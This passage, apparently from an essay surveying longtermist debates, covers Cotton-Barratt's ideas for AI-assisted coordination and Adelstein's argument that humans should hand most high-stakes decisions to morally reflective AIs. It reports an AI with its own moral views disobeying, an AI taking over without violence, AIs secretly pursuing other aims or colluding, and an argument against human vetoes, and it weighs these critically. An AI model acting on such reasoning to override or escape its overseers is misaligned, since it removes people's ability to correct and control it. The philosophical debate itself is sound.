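Simon also asked MacAskill for cases where protopians and viatopians would do different things, since both want wealth, knowledge and peace. A reader who discussed the Forethought essays with Moorhouse made a more radical version of this challenge. The reader accepted that great futures are a narrow target, but pointed out that Moorhouse and MacAskill expect people to miss it even if they try. The reader preferred to think of society as a ship already sailing through better and worse regions of the sea, rather than as an expedition to one small island. On this view, we should improve the ship so that it reliably moves into better water, even if it never reaches the island.

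Moorhouse agreed that the island picture is misleading in some ways, since life on board also matters. He didn't think people should always do whatever makes a great future most likely. Asking whether an action makes great futures more likely is a rule of thumb for finding actions with high expected value, and it may fail. For example, it might lead someone to concentrate all power in a few hands and hope those people choose well.

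Suppose steady improvement would certainly lead to a future worth 4% of the best one, while a bold plan would lead to either the best future or one worth 1% of it. The bold plan has the higher expected value if its chance of success is above about 3%. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities well, so it would be reckless to give up certain gains for a plan that needs a 3% chance of success and might have only 2%. On an easygoing view, where steady improvement might reach 70% of the best value, there is little reason to gamble.

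Moorhouse hopes that both approaches will usually lead to similar actions, such as avoiding concentrated power. Cotton-Barratt's advice to support truth-seeking and cooperation also fits both. But the philosopher Gerald Gaus, whom the reader cited, describes cases where the nearest improvement leads away from the best society. Settling space quickly could be such a case if it improved everyone's life now but permanently gave most of the galaxies to whoever arrived first.

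### Using AI to build a better process

Cotton-Barratt thinks AI could help people reach good reflective governance. He gives priority to systems that could learn what people want and negotiate for them, perhaps starting with unimportant matters. This could let far more people reach agreements. Other systems could help people find wise actions or make progress in philosophy. Very trustworthy ones could confirm, without revealing confidential information, that someone had kept a promise. He considers personal assistants useful but less important to support, because companies will pay to develop them anyway.

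He would rather have tools that help many people coordinate than a single system that takes over. If people later choose to hand control to one system, they will at least have reached a good process first. He also prefers an agreement among 100,000 people to one among 100, even if nobody can arrange one among eight billion.

Cotton-Barratt's proposal to align AI with the good itself is much more tentative. Developers would try to give an AI the skill of moral reflection and a reasonable starting point, such as a lot of writing about what humans value, and make reflection one of its core values. If convergence is true, the AI would then work out what is good. He thinks this might be easier than aligning AI with humans. But he doesn't know how anyone could be confident that the AI would keep reflecting properly as it became far more intelligent, and a failure might be severe.

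He therefore also suggests that, as a backup, developers could build AI systems that obey humans and accept correction from them, but also give the systems a basic moral education in case they end up in control. He worries most that this education could make the systems harder to control, since an AI with its own moral views might disobey when it thought morality required it. Forethought similarly argues that an AI that cared somewhat about people might take over without violence and leave them a flourishing society on Earth.

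Matthew Adelstein, a former visiting scholar at Forethought who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, goes much further in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026). He argues that humans should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions, because he expects such AIs to be more virtuous, more intelligent and faster than people. He thinks they should also be willing to change their values in response to moral arguments, since AIs that permanently adopted present human values would also adopt our mistakes.

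He sets several conditions for the handoff. People should first have strong evidence that the AIs aren't secretly pursuing other aims. The AIs should be very good at philosophy, have stable preferences and be unwilling to lock in their current values. They should also have proved themselves on less important decisions. Humans could keep the solar system while the AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe. If the handoff happened early, a legal process should allow humans to take back control.

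Adelstein guesses that a future based on a compromise between reasonable moral views is worth less than 10% of an optimal one, and that an unguided future is worth less than 10% of the compromise. That would make an unguided future worth less than 1% of an optimal one. On these guesses, even a handoff with a 5% chance of leading to an optimal future would look worthwhile if failure meant a future worth nothing. But failure could be much worse than nothing, for example if the AIs created vast numbers of suffering minds. People could also often improve the odds by waiting.

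A commenter on the essay for Forethought thought the real danger was that someone would capture the AIs. States and companies can rewrite an AI's mind, which nobody can yet do to a person's, and whoever gained access to AIs that ran every institution would control all those institutions at once. Adelstein replied that AIs controlled by companies or states presumably wouldn't be virtuous, so they wouldn't meet his conditions. The commenter answered that a company could build virtuous AIs to encourage a handoff and then seize control of them.

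The reader's answer is a serious problem for the proposal, because Adelstein's conditions mostly concern the AIs before the handoff, while the risk of capture continues for as long as they rule. If that risk is just 0.1% a year, the chance that someone captures them within a thousand years is 63%. Adelstein proposes safeguards, such as requiring AIs from several companies to agree on a plan while investigators check for collusion, but the reader thought a small conspiracy could manipulate them all. Whether the proposal would work depends largely on whether the AIs could make themselves harder to capture over time, just as a good process in the threshold model has to keep reducing its risk of disaster.

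MacAskill considered a cruder version of the idea in a 2018 interview that MichaelA collected. He said that telling very intelligent AIs to work out what is right and then do it would be "quite a reckless thing to do", although he was sympathetic to moral realism. He wanted AIs to offer arguments and perhaps new moral experiences, while humans made the judgements. He was also open to gradually handing decisions over to AIs, perhaps over a very long time.

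Adelstein objects to leaving humans in charge because they would overrule judgements better than their own. He compares it to giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. But people can tell that Carlsen is better than a beginner because he wins. In a follow-up essay, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Adelstein grants that people generally can't verify the answers to philosophical questions, though he thinks it reasonably likely that AIs could still learn to do philosophy well. Until people can tell whether an AI's judgement is better than theirs, a human veto will sometimes block a good decision, but it may also be the only protection against a confident mistake.
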